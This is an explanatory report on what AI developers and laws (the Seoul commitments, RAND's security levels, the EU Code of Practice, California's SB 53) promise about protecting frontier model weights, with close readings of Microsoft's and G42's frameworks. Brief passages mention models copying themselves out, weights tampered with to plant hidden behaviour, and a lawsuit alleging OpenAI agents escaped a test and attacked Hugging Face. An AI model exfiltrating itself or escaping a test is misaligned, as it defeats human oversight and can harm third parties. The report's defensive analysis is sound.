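# What Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and other AI developers promise about securing model weights

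## What did companies promise in Seoul about protecting model weights?

Sixteen AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The commitments also cover the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI, the Abu Dhabi company G42, the coding start-up Magic, the Canadian firm Cohere, the chipmaker NVIDIA and South Korea's Naver.

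### What a thief gets

Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power and data, and produces a file containing the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture (the model's structure before training), but RAND's researchers thought an attacker might work that out from the weights.

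Their size makes model weights easier to protect. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so they take time to copy and monitoring software has a chance to detect the transfer, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Most staff who work with a model also don't need to read the whole file, so a company can have them use the model through software that doesn't let them copy the weights.

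A company that offers a model through a website or a paid interface keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can monitor what people ask, block answers, close accounts and change the model if a safeguard fails. It can do none of this with a copy that runs on someone else's machines. A copy keeps any training to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Magic acknowledges in its framework, which METR quotes, that its safeguards generally depend on the models being "securely in our possession". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a thief also faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that keeps a developer careful.

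A company can lose control of its weights if an attacker exfiltrates them, meaning copies them out of its systems without permission, or if someone with legitimate access leaks them by passing them on or posting them online. A defence against theft may do little against a leak, and vice versa. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing news reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both companies later signed the Seoul commitments.

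The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

Tampering is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker leaves the file in place but changes the weights, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour. The developer then goes on serving the altered model to its customers. RAND left tampering out of its study. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the strongest states, includes it, and so does California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

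In a deliberate release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes them open weights. Guarding any copy is pointless after that, so a promise to secure the weights can apply only before release.

A developer can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Even perfect security around the weights would not have stopped them, because a company has to send its model's answers to customers.

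### The wording of the pledge

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the UK government's official page for the pledge. AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text from September 2024. Model weights appear twice in the text.

The first passage is in a list of "current best practices" that the companies say they will follow. They promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". An insider threat is an employee or contractor who abuses legitimate access. Because the promise is only to invest, a company could keep it and still fail to protect its weights.

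In Paragraph III, the companies agreed to set thresholds, which are levels of risk they would consider intolerable without safeguards, and to explain how they will keep their models' risks below them. The paragraph lists "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as one example of a safeguard. It doesn't define "robust", and because the controls are only an example, a company could write mostly about other safeguards and still claim to have followed the paragraph.

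Both passages cover only unreleased weights. The natural reading of "unreleased" includes the weights of a model that a company sells access to without sharing the file. If a company publishes a model's weights, the promise stops applying to them on the day of release. The pledge also covers only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer whose models trail the leaders can therefore argue that the pledge doesn't yet require it to protect any weights.

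The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. Legal duties came later, in California and the European Union. The companies may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. They also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. The exception is especially relevant to security, because attackers can use a detailed account of a defence. Under the commitments, companies that rely on the exception should still give the details to trusted parties such as their home governments.

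Nine of the sixteen original signatories in AGORA's copy are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. All sixteen promised to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. On 7 February, the week before the summit, MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported that NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, which left them only days to meet the deadline.

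### RAND's five security levels

The Seoul text provides no way to compare one company's security with another's. RAND's report, from the middle of the same year, contains a scale for doing so, and Magic and Google DeepMind later cited it in their frameworks.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They then defined a security level for each class, SL1 to SL5, and listed the minimum controls a company would need to reach it. They generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically attempt the attack it protects against. Each level also includes all the controls of the levels below it.

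*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of the attackers, extends the scale to research ideas, and renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. Company frameworks use the older names.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
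| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with significant access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the resources of a state |
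| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL1 is roughly the security a company gets from modern cloud services with sensible settings. Staff log in with a second factor as well as a password, the system records who opened what, and the company does its best to encrypt the weights. RAND considered this sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

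SL2 requires a company to apply ordinary security measures everywhere. The weights stay on servers and never on laptops, a dedicated system holds the encryption keys, and outside reviewers examine the company's defences. RAND does not count insiders among the attackers at this level, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company that stopped at SL2 would still need to do more about the insider threats named in the Seoul pledge.

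At SL3, the company must assume an attacker may already be inside. Authorised staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions require approval from more than one person. The company runs a programme to detect insider threats and plants decoys that a thief might touch. It also maintains two independent layers of security, so a single failure does not expose the weights.

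SL4 is meant to stop attackers who can break software that everyone else believes is safe, and the important protections at this level shift to hardware. One example is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If a model takes up two terabytes and the connection allows one megabyte a second, copying it out takes about 23 days of uninterrupted transfer, which gives the defenders time to notice. Another is confidential computing, in which the chip protects the weights even while using them. RAND asks for four independent layers at this level.

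SL5 has eight requirements. Except when the model is serving customers, the weights must stay on a network with no outside connection, and nobody can get near them without supervision. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top state. A company that cites SL2 is therefore citing a fairly well-defined level, while SL4 and SL5 are much less well defined. RAND also stated that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so companies have no certificate to show that they meet one.

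A company that refers to the scale may also be adopting only part of it. Each level consists of a goal (the attacker to keep out) and a benchmark (the controls). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a footnote in which Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals and principles for its security levels but leaves out the concrete measures. Outsiders can learn from such a framework which attackers the company means to keep out, but not how it will do so.

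In 2024, RAND judged that the industry was far from SL5, the top of the scale. It listed urgent measures, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights and gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems. Most of these were feasible within about a year, but the leading companies had not yet fully implemented them. Protecting an internet-connected model against the strongest states was "currently not feasible", and the missing technology might take about five years to develop. Fully reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

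That judgement describes the middle of 2024, and companies have since had more than two years to improve. It is hard to tell from outside what they have done. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker noted that nobody states such things publicly.

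A draft plan that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is meant to make SL5, the top level of the scale, achievable by 2028 or 2029 for companies that choose to go that far. It concentrates on what takes longest to put in place, such as buildings and chips with the right security features. It leaves some basic problems open, including whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without government help. SL5 security did not yet exist in early 2026, so a company that promised it then would have been promising to build it.

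### Five questions for any promise

The Seoul text and RAND's scale suggest five questions to ask about any company's commitment to protect model weights: what triggers it, which attackers the company must stop, which controls it promises, who checks compliance, and what happens if the security is not ready.

Frameworks usually require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability. Timing matters as much as the level, because somebody can steal the weights as soon as training produces them. A company that tightens security only when it releases a model leaves the weights exposed during the months of testing and internal use beforehand.

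Words like "robust" and "appropriate" have a clear meaning only when they refer to a specific attacker. Security that is robust against a lone hacker may be useless against an intelligence agency, and the attacker's budget is a thousand times larger at SL5 than at SL3. The Seoul text names only one kind of attacker, insiders.

Even a long list of controls cannot replace naming the attacker a company aims to stop. RAND warned that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A company may guard its main servers well and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy elsewhere. If a company names an attacker but lists no controls, outsiders cannot judge whether it is close to being able to stop that attacker.

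In Seoul, the companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they keep to their frameworks. RAND's much stricter benchmarks require outside reviews from SL2 upwards. At SL3, the company must also hire an elite external team to attack its systems and give that team access to their design and code.

A model may become dangerous before its protection is finished. In Seoul the companies promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. For weight security, the promise not to develop is the important part, because a framework that only delays deployment leaves the weights on the company's servers, where they can still be stolen.

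A promise can answer one of these questions well and leave the rest open. Suppose a company wrote, "If testing shows that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, we will protect its weights with enhanced security measures." Real frameworks contain similar sentences. The trigger is clear, and an outsider who saw the test results could tell whether the model had reached it, but the security measures are undefined. One company could keep this promise by giving its staff hardware login keys, having its own security team approve the arrangement, and releasing the model the next day, while another could keep it by moving the model to an isolated network and inviting outside experts to try to break in.

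The promise would be more specific if it named the attackers the measures had to stop. If a company promised measures "sufficient to stop organised cybercrime groups and our own employees", which is roughly SL3, a critic could object if a single researcher was able to steal the weights. The critic would still not know whether the company planned to keep using the model while it built that protection.

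## What does the law require companies to say about weight security?

The Seoul pledge was voluntary, but by the end of 2025 the European Union and California had both adopted legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models to address the theft of weights. The EU's rules specify in more detail what the protection must include, while California's mostly hold a company to whatever it has chosen to publish.

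### The EU's Security Goal

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 55, these companies must give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection. The Act doesn't define "adequate". The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Commitment 6 of its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers security.

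Companies that sign the chapter agree to protect a model throughout its life, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release stay acceptable. Protection must start during development, but a company may add measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. The commitment ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, and it doesn't cover any model less capable than one already available for download.

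Each company must also define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security is meant to withstand. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The goal must take into account what the company's models can do now and what the company expects them to do later.

These categories look similar to those of RAND's SL3, but the Code sets no budget or skill level for the outsiders, so "non-state" could mean a lone amateur or a well-funded gang. The Code also doesn't name states as attackers. A company has to include them only if it expects them to attack, and it initially makes that judgement itself. The developer of a leading model would struggle to argue that no intelligence agency is interested in the model, though a developer further behind could argue this more plausibly.

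### The Code's list of controls

Naming attackers is only half of the commitment. An appendix to the Code lists objectives and pairs each one with a measure. A company may replace a measure with something else if the alternative achieves the same objective, and it must justify the change to the regulator. The list starts with ordinary precautions such as strong passwords, email filters and software updates. The entries that matter most for weights include these:

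| Objective | Measure in the Code |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure internal register of all devices and places that store the weights |
| Stop copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls, with alerts when someone tries |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
| Protect weights while the model runs | Confidential computing, "as appropriate" |
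| Limit access through software | Approval only for the people and programs that need it, with a check at least every six months |
| Make exfiltration harder | Limits on how fast data can leave through software that has access to the weights |
| Keep out hostile staff | Background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running the model |
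| Find weaknesses | Frequent simulated attacks, "as appropriate" |

Some of these controls are demanding. Confidential computing, for example, first appears at SL4 on RAND's scale. Others are weaker than RAND's equivalents. RAND requires outside security reviews from SL2 upwards, whereas the Code requires them only if the company's internal expertise is inadequate. A company that follows the appendix therefore ends up with controls from several RAND levels and can't claim any one level on that basis.

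The Code also requires paperwork that didn't exist under the Seoul commitments. A company's framework must outline the security measures it would need at each tier of risk. Before putting a model on the market, the company must normally send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report states the Security Goal, describes the measures, and explains how they meet the goal and how far they match relevant guidance (the Code gives RAND's report as an example). A company may send all this through a secure channel, so the regulator can learn much more about the company's security than the public can.

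### What signing does, and who signed

The European Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

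Of the nine developers covered here, Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter that covers weights, Safety and Security, and must meet the Act's transparency and copyright obligations in some other way. Meta refused to sign any of it. According to Euronews (2025), it argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". NVIDIA, G42, Magic and Naver do not appear on the Commission's list of signatories.

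A signature affects weight security only if the company offers a model advanced enough to count as a systemic risk. Any company that offers such a model in the EU must protect it adequately, whether or not it has signed. Meta therefore has the same duty under Article 55 as Microsoft, but it never promised to define a Security Goal or to work through the appendix.

The difference may be small in practice. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, concludes from the AI Office's questions that it expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If Mätzler is right, companies that didn't sign will still have to explain their security in roughly the Code's terms.

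### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market on or after that date. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Office had no power to enforce the rules for the first year. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

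According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, request that a company restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion.

For weight security, the power to demand documents and corrective measures is probably more useful than the power to withdraw a model, because withdrawal leaves the weights on the company's servers. Testing a model also reveals its capabilities but very little about who could steal its weights.

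The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, and the figure of more than 30 referred to questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the aim was to learn how companies prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. She didn't name the recipients, so it is unclear which of the nine developers, if any, had to answer.

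A company that ignores a request, or sends incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The AI Office still prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it has few staff to do this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported, before the powers took effect, that only 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. The office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. Their reports could matter a good deal for security because outsiders can rarely see weak controls.

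### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer". To qualify as one, a company must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

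Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA all earn far more than that, so whether they must publish a framework depends on the computing test. A start-up with less revenue doesn't have to publish one, however dangerous its model is. In the law's preamble, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation.

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law lists ten subjects for the framework, including the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Transfer" includes theft and leaks, and "modification" adds tampering, which the Seoul text doesn't mention. The clause doesn't specify how capable an attacker the company should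 plan for or which controls it should use.

SB 53's biggest change to the Seoul arrangement is that it requires companies to comply with their own frameworks. If a company's framework promised two-person approval for access to its weights, and the company then let engineers copy them without that approval, it would be breaking the law. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company is following its framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

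This gives companies a reason to write less, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one and the law sets no standard of precision. A company may also remove details from the published version to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, if it describes and justifies the cuts and keeps the full text for five years. It may weaken its promises too, but must then publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

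Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft or alteration of model weights counts as such an incident only if the breach "results in death or bodily injury". Copying weights doesn't immediately injure anyone, so a company could have its best model's weights stolen and have no duty under this clause to tell the state. If someone used the copy to hurt people a year later, investigators would first have to trace the harm back to the theft.

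Lawmakers narrowed the bill through amendments that, according to the California Legislature's analysis, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the framework duty covers, and a far smaller share of Amazon's. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

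California has other laws it can use against a company that overstates its security. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over an incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the case isn't about stolen weights, but California could bring a similar claim against a company that advertised protections it didn't have.

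### New York, Illinois and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Her office said then that the act would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the act, California's law and a newer Illinois law as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York is the second state that can penalise companies under the general approach of making developers publish their own rules.

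Congress may override these state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says the bill would affect laws "targeting the development of AI models", which would probably include SB 53's framework requirement. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law.

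A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would go further by placing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care, which is a general obligation to act with reasonable caution, could make a company answerable for careless handling of its weights even if its framework promised very little. Both texts were still drafts when these reports appeared, and neither had overridden any state law.

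### Is there a minimum level of protection?

California sets no minimum level of security for model weights. A large developer could publish a framework that promised only the controls of RAND's SL1, which are enough to stop an amateur. If it followed that framework, it would appear to satisfy the clause on weights, even if its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The same company would fall short of the EU Code because it would have no register of copies, no background checks and no Security Goal. The Code therefore sets a minimum list of topics to cover and objectives to reach, but it doesn't fix how strong the resulting security must be. Two companies could both complete the list even if one's defences would stop a criminal gang and a gang could get through the other's in a month. The AI Office would have to decide whether the weaker defences were "adequate".

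There are good reasons not to write RAND's higher levels into law. They are poorly defined, nobody could have met SL5 in 2026, and a fixed list of controls goes out of date. These objections are much weaker for SL2, so lawmakers could have required at least that level from every company whose models they thought could cause a catastrophe.

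## Which developers grade their security and draw on RAND?

Developers refer to RAND's security levels voluntarily, since no law requires them to reach one. Microsoft and Magic both cite RAND's report in their frameworks. Microsoft and G42 grade their security by how dangerous a model is, and G42 wrote its own four-level scale. Magic has no scale, but it promises to adopt one set of extra measures once its models show dangerous abilities.

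### Three ways to cite RAND

Some companies promise to follow good security practice and name RAND's report as one source for it. The report contains controls for five security levels, so a company that doesn't pick a level hasn't promised any particular control.

A company can also use the levels as a benchmark, either by comparing its own security with them or by consulting them when it decides how strong that security should be. Outsiders can then ask which level it chose and whether it met that level. But a company that promises only to measure itself against the levels can fall short of them and still keep its promise.

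A commitment to a specific security level is much stronger. For example, a company might promise, "Before a model reaches our high-risk threshold, its weights will have SL3 protection." RAND has published the controls for SL3, so an auditor with access could check each one, and a company still at SL2 when its model reached the threshold would have broken its promise.

Google DeepMind came fairly close to this in version 3.0 of its framework, which was current in December 2025. METR reproduces the security level that DeepMind recommends for each capability threshold. Level 2 is for models that reach the first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. Level 3 is for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 is for models that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI. These are only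 recommendations, and DeepMind adopts RAND's goals but not its controls. DeepMind also says the whole AI field must adopt level 4, so it hasn't promised to reach that level alone.

Microsoft, G42 and Magic don't tie any of their thresholds to a RAND level.

### How Microsoft decides what protection a model needs

The February 2026 edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes two rounds of testing. In the first, Microsoft runs an early-warning test, which it calls a leading indicator assessment, on any model covered by the frontier rules of laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It measures six general skills, including scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering, which Microsoft regards as forerunners of dangerous abilities. Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because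 easier ones would no longer separate leading models from the rest.

Microsoft runs the test during pre-training (the first phase, in which a model learns from large amounts of data), at the end of pre-training, after later training, and before release. It then repeats the test at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

The test also applies to any model that Microsoft fine-tunes using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, including other companies' models. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power the other company used, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations. The framework otherwise concerns Microsoft's own models, so a model that Microsoft only hosts for another developer appears to fall outside it.

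Microsoft says any model that "triggers" the early-warning test gets "robust baseline security protection". This most naturally means that protection begins once a model has to take the test, whatever the result. Microsoft would then be guarding the weights from some point in pre-training, long before release. That handles the timing problem well, but Microsoft doesn't list the baseline controls or name an attacker they should stop.

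Microsoft gives models that show frontier abilities a further, deeper assessment. Testers try to bring out everything the model can do, for instance by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, and they account for the resources a real attacker would have. Microsoft then scores the model as low, medium, high or critical on the dangerous abilities it tracks. Currently, only the scores for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy can lead to stronger security. Microsoft also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it is still working out how to test for them and has no thresholds for either.

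Microsoft bases a model's security on the score it gets before the company adds any safeguards. This is the right choice for protecting weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may lower its score, but someone who steals the weights can train it to stop refusing, so the security has to match what the model could do without the refusals.

Microsoft's assessors also consider how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. If another company publishes a model that gives similar help with weapons, Microsoft's model might get a lower score, and its weights would then get less protection. This is somewhat reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download, and the EU Code makes a similar exception.

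### Microsoft's high and critical tiers

| Model | Attacker the security should stop | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Any model that has to take the early-warning test | Not named | "Robust baseline" protection, with no list |
| High score on any tracked ability | "Most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | Examples: restricted access, several layers of controls, encrypted weights, simulated thefts |
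| Critical score on any tracked ability | Not named | "Likely" to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth |

The attackers in Microsoft's high tier are almost the same as those in RAND's SL3, which is security that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders. But Microsoft's promise does not necessarily amount to SL3, because RAND requires that the system would probably stop an attacker of a certain size (a team of ten with up to $1 million), while Microsoft promises to stop most of the criminal groups that exist. If most of those groups are weaker than RAND's team of ten, Microsoft could keep its promise with security that would fail against the strongest ones.

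The sentence is also ambiguous about insiders. If "most" applies only to the cybercrime groups, Microsoft is promising protection against insiders in general. If it also applies to insiders, the company accepts that some employees could get the weights out.

Microsoft gives examples of what it requires at the high tier. It keeps its access lists in good order and restricts the weights of its most capable models to core researchers and the safety and security teams. It encrypts the weights and layers its controls so that one can fail without exposing them. It also has teams simulate attackers trying to steal the weights, and brings in outsiders for this "where appropriate".

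RAND's list for SL3 goes further, with shared approval for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme, decoys and simulated attacks by an elite external team. Of these, Microsoft's examples include only the simulated attacks, and outside help with them is optional. The missing insider programme is the most noticeable gap, because insiders are one of only two kinds of attacker that Microsoft names. Microsoft's list gives only examples, so the company may well do more than it has written down, but readers of the framework can't tell whether a model at the high tier has SL3 protection.

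For a critical score, Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" but admits that these need further work and investment to be effective. It expects that developers will probably need tamper-resistant workstations that keep detailed logs. It also expects physical limits on how fast data can travel between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. RAND introduces such limits at SL4, where the attackers are the hacking groups and intelligence agencies of leading states, so Microsoft may have similar attackers in mind. However, it doesn't name them or commit to using either the workstations or the limits.

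Microsoft is therefore clearest about the less dangerous of its two upper tiers, although a model rated critical is the one a state would most want to steal. The gap is defensible, because RAND's experts disagreed in 2024 about what the higher levels require, and a company that names a state as its attacker before it can stop one is making an empty promise. Microsoft could still name the attacker now and leave the controls until later.

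The stronger security must be in place before Microsoft deploys the model. Until then, a high-scoring model might have only the baseline protection while staff test it or use it internally. Early testing shortens this period by letting Microsoft pause and add protection if a model improves sharply during training. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, but it doesn't specify whether unfinished security would count.

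Microsoft's executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a model. They receive a written case that Microsoft has reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the framework as part of the company's normal governance. The framework does not require an outside body to confirm that the weights have the protection required for their score.

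### When RAND became Microsoft's benchmark

The security passage in the first edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) is almost word for word the same as the current one. Both include the sentence about cybercrime groups and insiders, the same examples for the high tier and the same "likely" controls for the critical tier. The main difference is that Microsoft later removed several repeated sentences.

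Both editions list RAND's report among sources of good practice, alongside general standards such as NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The 2025 edition mentions RAND only in that list, so the report was just background reading.

In the 2026 edition, Microsoft added a sentence saying that it refers to RAND's security levels "as a benchmark to guide robustness requirements" when protecting unreleased weights and critical infrastructure. The framework's change log records only the two editions, so the sentence first appeared in February 2026. The log lists changes to the dangerous abilities, the models covered and the timing of reviews. It doesn't mention the new sentence, which presumably falls under "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

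The addition makes Microsoft's position a little firmer, because a customer or regulator can now ask which level guides the requirements for a high score, and Microsoft can't reply that it never adopted the scale. But the company still doesn't name a level, and it placed the sentence in a closing section on collaboration and learning, several pages after the security tiers, which don't refer to the benchmark. Microsoft may privately treat "high" as SL3 and "critical" as SL4, but it could change that without altering the framework.

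Other revisions affect when the security tiers apply. In 2025 the early-warning test covered any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that Microsoft's teams expected to have frontier abilities or were optimising for them. Microsoft now relies on the scope of the law instead. That scope is easier to check than a company's expectations, but it means legislators decide which models are covered. If Congress overrode the state laws, the EU's AI Act could still bring a model within the framework. A model that no such law covered would not automatically get even the baseline protection, however advanced Microsoft's staff thought it was.

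Microsoft also used to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now does so only after a material change to the risk of a deployed model, for example if customers become able to fine-tune it. The deeper assessment produces the score that determines a model's security, so a model could keep its old tier while people find better ways to use it. Microsoft still runs the early-warning test every six months, which may catch some of these cases.

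The company now sets a minimum of one internal review of the framework every twelve months, down from one every six. But it also promises to publish all material revisions within 30 days, the same deadline as in California's law. The first edition promised to publish updates only "where appropriate".

### G42's four Security Mitigation Levels

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, announced its framework on 6 February 2025 (G42, 2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quote the full document at length in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They did the work at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation that, like METR, had helped G42 choose which dangerous abilities to monitor. G42 calls its security tiers Security Mitigation Levels. Their definitions don't refer to RAND's scale, and their numbering doesn't match it.

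| G42 level | Models it is meant for | Objective | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal hazardous abilities | No new protection needed | None; G42 may publish the weights |
| 2 | Abilities that require controlled access | Make it "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, could obtain the weights | Permissions by role, access only from approved locations, limits on access attempts, separate networks for the weights, simulated attacks by internal teams and outside experts |
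| 3 | Models nearing abilities that could help state programmes | Resist "even concerted attempts, with support from state programs" to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets | Everything in level 2, plus approval by several people for sensitive operations, encryption in storage and transit, regular replacement of encryption keys, and checks on every user |
| 4 | Not specified; "maximum safeguards" | Resist concerted attempts with state support to steal the weights | Left until models need level 3 |

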